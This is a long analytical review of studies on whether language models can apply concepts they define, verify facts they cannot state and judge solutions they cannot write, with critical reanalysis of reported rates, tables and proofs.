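The models were much better at recognizing instances than at producing them in game theory, but the reverse was true for psychological biases. The overall figures don't show this difference, and they also depend on whether accuracy is corrected for guessing. Raw accuracy is about 73% for classification and 60% for generation, but after the correction, classification scores 0.45 and generation 0.60.

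The tasks explain much of the difference. To test one game theory concept, Pareto optimality, a model had to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Sometimes the model also could not use the same number twice. A model that knows what Pareto optimality is could fail this task by miscounting, while classifying a finished table takes less work.

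The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and a two-to-one vote was enough to decide the correct answer. In one post, a man worries about his girlfriend's secrecy with her phone, and reasonable people could disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism". Writing a new example of a bias is easier than judging such posts, because the writer can make the bias as obvious as necessary.

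In the generation task, each model also produced only 32 examples, so its rate has a standard error of about 0.09 and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The editing result depends mainly on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

### Judging their own examples

A model with a high potemkin rate might represent a concept consistently but incorrectly, or it might have no consistent representation of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to produce five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, each model classified each of its own examples as an instance or a non-instance. The researchers' incoherence score is the share of classifications that contradicted the original request, doubled so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than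 chance.

They also ran an automated test that needs no expert labels. It starts with a question that the model has answered correctly from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model writes five related questions and answers them, then writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. Finally, it grades the answers in new queries, and any verdict that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. In the paper's example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then graded that answer as wrong.

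| Model | Incoherence (scaled) | Potemkin rate in the automated test (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 0.03 | 0.66 |
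| Overall | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Both columns show doubled rates, so GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its examples and o3-mini on between 1% and 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did no better than chance at judging their own game theory examples. It is less convincing for the other seven models, which contradicted themselves less than 10% of the time. The score also doesn't distinguish between a model that produced a bad example and recognized it as bad and one that produced a good example and misjudged it.

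Mancoridis and colleagues describe the automated rate as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. If a model rejects its own answer, then either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and they count both as misunderstanding. If it accepts an answer with an unintended error, the test misses the failure. This assumes that every unexpected verdict comes from misunderstanding the concept, which is doubtful. The model may have written an ambiguous question or failed to plant a real error. It was also told to pass an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, so it could reject a right answer over a trivial flaw. The 0.62 is better read as a rate of self-disagreement under strict grading, which could be higher or lower than the rate of real misunderstanding.

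### Why reasoning models were more coherent but not more accurate

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had some of the lowest incoherence scores, but their potemkin rates in the automated test were no better than those of ordinary models. The LessWrong critique identifies this discrepancy as needing an explanation, and the paper doesn't give one.

A model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong. One that consistently treated haikus as having lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would have an incoherence score of zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash comes close to this in game theory, where it failed all nine generation tasks but contradicted itself on only 8% of its own examples. Those examples had no extra conditions, which probably also made them easier to get right.

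The two tests also involve different tasks. In the incoherence test, models judge whole examples that they generated to be clearly right or clearly wrong. In the automated test, they look for subtle errors that they planted themselves, so a model that is better at planting errors faces a harder test. A model that accepted everything would miss every planted error and get a potemkin rate of 1, while one that was too strict would reject its own correct answers. The published rates combine these two kinds of mistake, so they don't show which was more common in reasoning models.

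The benchmark with independent answers allows a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and trained R1 to reason. R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples and V3 about 24%. On the Reddit posts, R1 was wrong 41% of the time and V3 35%. These results are roughly what one would expect if reasoning helps with calculation but not when the right answer is a majority vote about someone's state of mind. That doesn't explain the editing results, where R1 did worse than V3 in all three subjects, with an overall rate of 0.52 against 0.36.

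R1 has the same architecture as V3 but made less than half as many errors in classifying games, so architecture alone doesn't determine how well a model applies what it can define. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that models can explain principles they can't reliably carry out because explaining and executing rely on separate, uncoordinated pathways, and it attributes this "split-brain syndrome" to the architecture of language models. A defender of this theory could reply that R1 gets around the limit by writing out the steps, without removing it.

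### Do people who can define a concept understand it?

The study's most serious gap is that the researchers didn't test people on the benchmark. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that someone who can define a concept can also use it, and infer that the models fail in ways people don't. But according to the LessWrong critique, students often memorize definitions for exams without being able to apply them, and some people can give examples of a concept they couldn't define.

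The researchers reply that their appendix contains mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. Some of the examples are persuasive. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then couldn't name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would work. But the researchers picked these examples because they looked unlike human mistakes, so we can't tell from them how many of the other failures look that way. It would be useful to know how many economics students who can define Pareto optimality would pass the generation task.

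There is also evidence that people don't always apply simple rules they can state. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Lupyan in which people who could correctly explain odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400. If a correct definition of "even number" doesn't guarantee that a person can apply it, it's hard to see why a correct definition of "hyperbaton", a reordering of words for emphasis, would.

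People who misjudge 798 may well have made a slip that they would correct if asked to look again. If we allow for that, we should make the same allowance for models, since GPT-4o did recognize that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out" when asked.

A related objection is that one correct definition is too little to serve as a keystone. In the conference version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues write that we would trust someone who could define a haiku "and provide a few examples", but their benchmark required only the definition. They anticipated this objection and simulated larger keystones, requiring a correct definition plus up to four correct classifications. They then estimated how often a model would answer ten more questions about the concept correctly. The estimate rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications, a gain they call modest.

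Getting ten out of ten is hard, though. If errors are independent, someone who is right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, and someone who is right 85% of the time has about a 20% chance. So 0.40 is compatible with fairly good use of a concept. The simulation shows that adding a few questions isn't enough to make the keystone reliable for these models, but it doesn't show that the same keystone would be reliable for people.

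The claim that humans could not make the models' mistakes therefore has much less support than the claim that the models' definitions were a poor guide to their performance. The LessWrong critique accepts something close to the second claim. Its author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the tasks, and the correct figure for generation and editing is 40%.

### Newer models

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. *PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar design to four newer ones: Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. It uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule that turns one colored grid into another. Each model writes its rule as a computer program, so researchers can check exactly what the rule implies.

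On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, classifications agreed with the rules the models had stated in 84% to 94% of cases, and grids produced under constraints agreed in 67% to 87%. On a second set, P-ARC, agreement was lower, at 56% to 68% for classification and 22% to 55% for production. These figures include cases in which the stated rule was wrong, so they are not potemkin rates. Part of the advantage for classification is an artifact, because classification is a yes/no decision and most of the right answers are no, while a grid has to match exactly. Still, the newer models often stated one rule and followed another.

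Smaller models show a large gap in a task that requires action. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had two of them play a game in which firms compete by choosing locations. Going by the published percentages, GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in 37 of 135 cases and carried it out in one. GPT-5-mini described it correctly in 36 cases and carried it out in 20. Under one way of prompting, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in seven cases and carried it out in seven, but the paper's gap figures imply that it didn't follow the strategy in four of the seven cases where it had described it. The paper's conclusion that the gap had closed is therefore too generous. Equal averages can hide failures on individual questions, which is why the potemkin rate counts only questions about concepts that a model has defined correctly.

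The best current models can almost always apply a definition stated in the prompt, even when it conflicts with a word's usual meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a test with 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a familiar term a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. This is a simpler version of the problem because the prompt supplies the definition, so the test doesn't show whether a model can apply a definition it has to recall.

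Recognizing a correct definition is a different task from writing one. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. All five models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at catching false definitions than at accepting genuine ones. The researchers had expected models to accept nearly all the genuine definitions and miss many of the false ones. Most of the models rejected many genuine definitions, and some invented reasons for doing so. Opus 4.6 was more lenient, and often accepted definitions after noticing problems with them. Reasoning did not consistently help.

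Some of these rejections may be fair. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that determines the structure and training of a neural network, and the false version doesn't mention neural networks. But other kinds of machine learning also have hyperparameters, so an expert might well object to the official wording. The result still matters for the choice of keystone, because a model that can write an acceptable definition may reject the standard one.

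## The case that models recognize facts they cannot state

A model may define a concept correctly and then misapply it. With isolated facts, such as names, dates and scores, researchers more often report the opposite problem, where the model can't state the answer but confirms it when someone proposes it. Davidson and colleagues studied this in the most detail, first by teaching models invented facts and then by testing commercial models on real ones.

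They point out that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for at least three different things:

- Factual gaps are like the difference between recall and recognition in people. The answer is clearly right or wrong, and researchers can trace it to particular training sentences.
- Computational gaps arise when a problem is hard to solve but easy to check, like a sudoku. The result is just as clear, but the skill draws on many scattered training examples.
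- Aesthetic gaps are like a reader's ability to recognize great prose without being able to write it. Nobody can measure the result objectively, and its sources in the training data are even more diffuse.

Evidence for one kind of gap is little evidence for or against the others. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku, but a basketball score can't be checked just by looking at it. A model must have learned something about the game to confirm the score, just as it must to state it. Davidson and colleagues also use this division to explain why West and colleagues, who tested a different class of task, found models better at production than recognition.

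The measures treat the model as something that a user consults. A fact has a subject x, a relation r and a correct answer y\*, such as France, capital and Paris. The production score is the probability that model m gives the correct answer, averaged over all the facts (E stands for the average):

U_G = E[P_m(y\* | x, r)]

For verification, the user proposes a wrong answer ỹ with probability α and the correct one otherwise:

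U_V = E[(1 − α) · P_m(yes | x, r, y\*) + α · P_m(no | x, r, ỹ)]

Davidson and colleagues set α to 0.5, so U_V is the average of the share of true proposals accepted and the share of false proposals rejected. They define a version of the gap that accounts for guessing, but the gaps they publish for commercial models are plain differences, U_V − U_G.

### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders can't tell how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore made up 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories, including politics, medicine and religion. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Ten paraphrases of each fact made 1,500 training sentences. They trained eight open models on these sentences, with one smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and one larger model (11 to 14 billion) from each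 of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families. The training data contained none of the test questions.

In every model, verification improved before production did. Production usually caught up with more training, though the gap between them never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would miss it.

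The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, and production of the invented facts collapsed. Verification declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher score, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. This time the loss on the original sentences rose as production collapsed, but it did not predict verification.

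In a separate experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every sentence about a fact and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. Accepting both may not be a mistake for some facts, since a disease can have two cures and no sentence told the models that the old cure, Hoibalbali, had stopped working. But it would be a mistake for an office that only one person can hold, and news about a new holder may not mention the old one.

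The false proposals are the weak point of these experiments. The examples in the paper's appendix pair an invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria. The researchers chose real diseases so that the right answer would clearly be no. But a model could pass this test after learning only that Hoibalbali belongs with other unfamiliar names. Pairing Hoibalbali with a different invented disease from the training sentences would have been a harder test. Some of the early rise in verification may therefore reflect familiarity with the names rather than knowledge of which drug cures which disease.

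### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, released in late 2025 and early 2026, to see whether the same pattern appears in commercial models. They used facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get the most coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning lottery numbers get very little. For each fact, they tested whether the model could state it, accept the true value and reject a false one. False closing values were within 2% of the true ones, false basketball scores were off by 1 to 10 points, and false lottery results had two of their five numbers changed.

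Performance went through three stages as coverage increased. Models could neither state nor verify the most obscure facts. With somewhat more coverage, they could verify facts but not reliably state them, and they could do both for well-covered facts. These stages came in the same order in the experiment with invented facts. Share prices reached the last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

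The table shows averages over the three kinds of fact. The last column corrects verification for guessing, which Davidson and colleagues did not do for these figures.

| Model | Production | True accepted | False rejected | Verification | Verification, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
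| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Developers distilled the smaller models, training them to imitate larger ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap, from 0.28 to 0.39 in the GPT family and from 0.18 to 0.31 in the Gemini family. But after the correction, no model's verification score exceeds its production score by more than 0.02.

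Guessing alone would make the uncorrected gap wider in weaker models. If a model knows a share K of the facts and guesses yes or no on the rest, its production score is K and its verification score is K + (1 − K)/2. The gap is then (1 − K)/2, which grows as K falls. For GPT 5.4, with K = 0.45, the predicted gap is 0.275 and the published gap is 0.28. For Flash Lite, the predicted gap is 0.32 and the published gap is 0.31. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest published gap, even though its verification was worse than guessing.

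More reasoning didn't close the gap either. When Davidson and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to medium, production scores changed by no more than 0.01.

### Settling a dispute about a score

Averages over so many facts can hide a real gap in the middle stage. In an example that Davidson and colleagues work through, Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. For games from that period, GPT 5.4 stated the score correctly 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives the results of asking the model about both claims:

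| | Rejects Bob's score (88%) | Accepts Bob's score (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score (80%) | Alice wins: 70% | Both accepted: 10% |
| Rejects Alice's score (20%) | Neither accepted: 17.6% | Bob wins: 2.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two verdicts are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that remembers the game will tend to get both right. Depending on how strongly the verdicts are correlated, Alice could win anywhere from 68% to 80% of the time and Bob from 0% to 12%. But Alice's chance is always 68 percentage points higher than Bob's, which matches the model's verification score of 0.68 after correcting for guessing.

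Davidson and colleagues compare this with the "coin flip" of asking for the score directly. That comparison understates production a little, because a wrong score from the model will seldom match Bob's. If Alice and Bob toss a coin whenever the model's answers don't settle their dispute, Alice wins about 75% of the time when they ask for the score and 84% of the time when they ask about both claims. Verification is still better, but the sample had only 50 games per year. The difference between 0.68 and 0.50 is a little under two standard errors if the scores vary independently, so this example alone doesn't establish a gap.

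### Why confirming might be easier than stating

Judging an answer takes one choice between yes and no, while stating it requires the model to choose correctly among all the alternatives at every step. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more formally that to produce only valid answers, a model must in effect be able to tell valid answers from invalid ones. Anything that makes them hard to tell apart should therefore also cause the model to produce errors.

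Their proof concerns base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. Consider a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E, and let |V| and |E| be the number of each. Let err be the probability that the model produces an error. The same model can also serve as a classifier that calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the classifier's test consists of texts drawn from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half consists of errors picked at random. If err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that it gets wrong, then

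err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after ordinary training, because if it were large, just scaling those probabilities up or down could lower the training loss.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces such errors more than twice as often as they appear there. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. For a calibrated model, the missing probability must be on other texts below the cutoff. Valid texts there can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so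 any missing probability beyond that is on errors.

For example, suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the cutoff is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

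Doubling err_iiv has the same effect as correcting for guessing, because the corrected score on a balanced yes/no test is 1 − 2 · err_iiv. Apart from the two small terms, the inequality means that a base model's rate of valid responses can't exceed its corrected verification score. But the rate and the score can be equal, so the proof doesn't show that a gap remains after the correction.

The result also doesn't directly show what happens when a user asks a yes/no question. The classifier uses the model's own probabilities, so it is closer to probability scoring. Its test also gives every error the same chance of appearing, so Sydney would be no more likely to appear than Hobart. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), applies the claim that production is harder than recognition only to calibrated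 models. Commercial models go through further training that can change their calibration, and a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors.

The theory does fit the finding that coverage matters. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

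### The proposed answer as a cue

A proposed answer can also help a model by reminding it of something it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, could either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as known if the model could answer four questions without that text, two in the article's order and two in reverse. To pass each test or question, the model had to be right in more than half of its attempts.

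By these definitions, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first. The definitions exaggerate the difference, because passing one of two tests is much easier than passing all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the actual exaggeration is smaller but could still be substantial.

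The results for reversed questions are more convincing. If an article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reversed question asks which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when asked direct questions, which follow the article's order, and 74% when asked reversed ones. In multiple choice, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. Guessing can't explain this, since both kinds of question had four options.

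Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions. A simpler explanation is that when Oasis is one of the options, a model can go from the band to the club, the direction it learned. It may have no usable link from the club to the band. Tulving's results with word pairs depended on the cue in a similar way.

The same study qualifies the finding that reasoning doesn't help. When Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning on, models designed to reason could answer questions about 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was 5% to 20%. Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium effort, so their models were reasoning in both conditions, and a little reasoning may be enough to recover most of the facts that reasoning can.

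### Models that say yes too often

A model that accepts every proposal would appear to recognize every fact. Davidson and colleagues therefore report affirmation bias, the share of true proposals accepted minus the share of false ones rejected. The bias is 0.18 for GPT 5.4, 0.22 for Flash Lite and close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning made it much worse in GPT 5.4 mini, which at medium effort accepted 91% of true proposals, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

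The wording of a question also affects the verdicts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes/no questions. In English, all five chose the second label more often when it was expressed as "no". GPT-4o chose it for 2,145 of 3,394 questions, up from 1,265. When Braun instead asked whether the models disagreed, "no" stood for the first label, and all five chose that label less often than in the original wording. GPT-4o chose it 1,476 times, down from 2,129. The models therefore moved towards the second label whichever word expressed it, which conflicts with Braun's conclusion that they lean towards "no" whatever it means. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. A yes/no test can therefore overstate or understate recognition, depending on the model and the wording.

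Affirmation bias, a general habit of saying yes, could also explain why models accept outdated answers. Davidson and colleagues tested this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in which one song holds each rank. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, using either songs that had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later, or random songs from near the top of the chart. The right answer was always no, so affirmation bias would affect both kinds of question. Yet the odds that GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would reject a song were about 40% lower when it had held the rank in a nearby week.

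That is good evidence that related facts interfere, but not necessarily that outdated ones do. Gemini 3 Flash was about as likely to be misled by songs from later weeks as by songs from earlier ones, which suggests that it mixed up neighboring weeks. GPT 5.4 was misled more often by songs from earlier weeks, which fits interference from outdated answers better.

Some verdicts come from reasoning about the test rather than from memory. When Davidson and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about old lottery results, it assumed in one case that such prompts usually contain accurate data. In another, it concluded that the numbers were probably made up to test whether it would hallucinate.

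Refusals can also make the gap look wider than it is, because a model may decline to state an answer that it would have got right. GPT 5.4 nano refused most requests to state the less widely covered facts, but no model ever refused to verify one. Nano's refusals were sensible, since it would probably have been wrong, but they make its production and verification scores hard to compare. Gemini 3 Flash never refused to state a fact, so refusals can't have affected its gap.

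An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found almost no gap on factual questions. When Qwen-2 models filtered their own answers to trivia questions, their accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned the facts well enough for the gap to close, but even the largest model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. A likelier explanation is that the models had to judge their own mistakes. A model already rates the answer it gives as plausible, so if that answer is wrong, the model is less likely to reject it than a wrong answer chosen at random. A model might therefore be useful for checking someone else's claims but of little use for correcting its own answers.

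## Whether models judge solutions better than they write them

Davidson and colleagues call the gaps in mathematics, programming and puzzles computational. In these areas, a model can check a proposed solution by working through it step by step, without having to remember the answer, even if it failed to solve the problem itself. Many people therefore expect checking to be easier than solving. Developers rely on this when they have a model judge its own answers and then train it on the ones it judges to be right.

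### Why checking is not automatically easier

The expectation that models judge solutions better than they write them draws support from the theory of computation. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a program can check a finished sudoku of any size by going through each row, column and box. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no program can quickly solve all sudokus of every size.

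That tells us little about a language model reading a solution written in ordinary prose. The theory describes how the work grows as the hardest problems get larger, not how hard any single problem is. It also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that a program can check the solution mechanically. A program can check a sudoku grid this way, but to check an answer like "the train arrives at 4:15", a reader has to follow the reasoning and spot any flaw, or solve the problem again. A model that misread the question when it wrote the solution may well misread it again when it checks.

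Some solutions to hard problems can be checked without relying on the model's judgment. If a model writes a proof for a proof assistant such as Lean, the software checks every step, and if it writes a program, someone can run tests on it. The dispute is about solutions that the model has to judge itself.

### Filtering a model's own answers

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement a model gets from filtering or reweighting its own answers. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, which for a math problem is the chance that an answer is right. A verifier g gives each answer a score û_g, and a function w turns the score into a weight. The reweighted model f[w(û_g)] produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times its weight. The gap is

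gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In the simplest version, w is 1 for answers that pass a cutoff and 0 for the rest. When the model judges its own answers, f and g are the same.

For example, suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem, of which 40 are right. When it checks them, it accepts 30 of the right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are right, so filtering has raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, and the gap is 10 points.

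This model isn't better at judging answers than at writing them. It accepted 75% of right answers and rejected 50% of wrong ones. After correcting for guessing, its verification score is 0.25, compared with 0.40 for production. The gap is positive whenever a model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so it shows whether the model's judgments are useful for improving its answers, but not whether the model judges answers better than it writes them.

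Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In the example, this is 10/60, or 17%.

Song and colleagues measured how well base models write and judge solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and then judged each answer once. In one method, called multiple choice, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.

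Step-by-step judging always helped medium-sized and large models, by up to about 4 percentage points. Reading off probabilities sometimes helped more but could also do harm. When the researchers kept only the 20% of answers with the highest probability of being correct, Qwen-1.5 7B gained 7.4 points, but the larger Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves in this way, but their results are less clear. Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits the conclusion. Qwen-2 0.5B, which they also name as an example, improved in seven of the eight settings they tried, by up to 4.6 points from a starting accuracy of 26%. Llama 2 7B gained up to 2.3 points. For both, most of the larger gains came from using the model's probabilities to judge answers, and step-by-step judging added less than one point. Small models may therefore carry some information about which of their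 answers are right but be unable to reach it by reasoning.

### Does the gap grow with scale?

With some methods, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. With scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose with model size in five of the six model families. In the sixth, Qwen-1.5, it fell from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4B and 7B models, then rose to 15.0% for the 72B model. Several families have only two or three models, too few to establish the shape of a curve. The pattern also disappeared in two of the three families of chat models tested.

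Part of the increase follows from the definition. If p is the model's accuracy on a question, a the share of right answers it accepts and b the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

relative gap = p(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The relative gap rises with p even if a and b stay the same. With the rates from the example above (a = 0.75 and b = 0.50), a model that was right 80% of the time instead of 40% would have a relative gap of 29% instead of 17%, although the plain gap would shrink from 10 points to 6.

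Higher accuracy explains only part of the rise in the relative gap. Between the 1.8B and 72B versions of Qwen-1.5, accuracy rose from 33% to 75%, and the relative gap with step-by-step verdicts rose from 4.5% to 21.8%. If the larger model had been no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, its relative gap would have been roughly 10%. So larger models probably judge better, but the relative gap exaggerates the improvement.

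Song and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers. The gain was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger writer, whose mistakes were harder to detect.

Sudoku provides the closest test of the analogy with P and NP. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles and had the models reason both when solving and when checking. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 9% to 26% and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 2% to 7%. Smaller models gained practically nothing, and the 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 got slightly worse, even though a person who knows the rules could check such a grid in under a minute. The researchers suggest that most models have seen people check mathematics in their training data but have rarely seen anyone check a sudoku, so they may not have learned how.

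Even where filtering worked, the gains soon stopped. When the researchers repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own accepted answers to math problems, the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds. The 7B model also became less likely to find a right answer in many attempts. This happened when the 72B model judged the answers, but not when the researchers filtered them using the true solutions. The verifier probably accepted wrong answers to some questions, and training made the model repeat them.

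### Choosing the best of several answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more negative conclusion. They had 14 models write several answers to each question and choose the best one, then compared the chosen answers' scores with those of answers picked at random from the same lists. Of the 56 tests, which covered math, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, only two showed a statistically significant advantage for the chosen answers. Both were on trivia questions, where choosing raised LLaMA-2 70B's score by 3.2 points and GPT-3.5's by 2.1.

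Jiang and colleagues describe their measure as a comparison between discriminating and generating. But a score of zero means that the model chose among its own answers no better than at random. Like the gap that Song and colleagues measure, the score shows whether the model's judgments help it choose better answers.

The two studies tested five of the same base models on the same set of math problems. The gains below are in percentage points, and those from Song and colleagues are for step-by-step yes/no verdicts.

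| Base model | Accuracy (Song) | Gain from filtering (Song) | Accuracy (Jiang) | Gain from choosing (Jiang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | +0.2 | 9.2% | −0.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6% | +1.1 | 16.8% | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4% | +4.0 | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | +2.7 | 38.6% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.2% | +3.9 | 77.7% | +1.1 |

Except for Llama 3 8B, the results differ by less than three points. Much of the disagreement is about whether small gains count. Song and colleagues averaged over 128 answers per question, so even a slight preference for right answers shows up. Jiang and colleagues had only one choice per question, so their result is noisier. Their gain of 2.2 points for Llama 2 70B had a p-value of 0.12, which suggests they would have needed a gain of about three points for significance. They could easily have missed effects as small as those Song and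 colleagues found.

Shared errors limit the gains further. If a model's answers to a question are all wrong or all right, choosing among them makes no difference. Suppose that on 100 questions, the answers are all right on 70, all wrong on 20 and half right on 10. A random pick would score 75% on average. A perfect judge would score only 80%, and one that chose correctly on seven of the ten mixed questions would score 77%. A gain of two points could therefore come from quite good judgment. This matters most for strong models such as GPT-4-turbo, which answered 93.6% of the math problems correctly and reached 94.3% by choosing.

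The scoring rule also lowered the measured gain from choosing, because Jiang and colleagues gave a model the score of its worst answer whenever it failed to name one of the options. They report that this usually happened less than 5% of the time, but even that could hide a true gain of only a point or two.

None of this explains the worst results. LLaMA-2 7B scored 37% on trivia when one of its answers was picked at random and 20% when it chose for itself, so it must have picked wrong answers more often than chance or often failed to name an option. The format of the choice doesn't seem to be the main problem. Jiang and colleagues also had models score each answer separately and took the highest-scoring one, which made little difference. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't reliably help.

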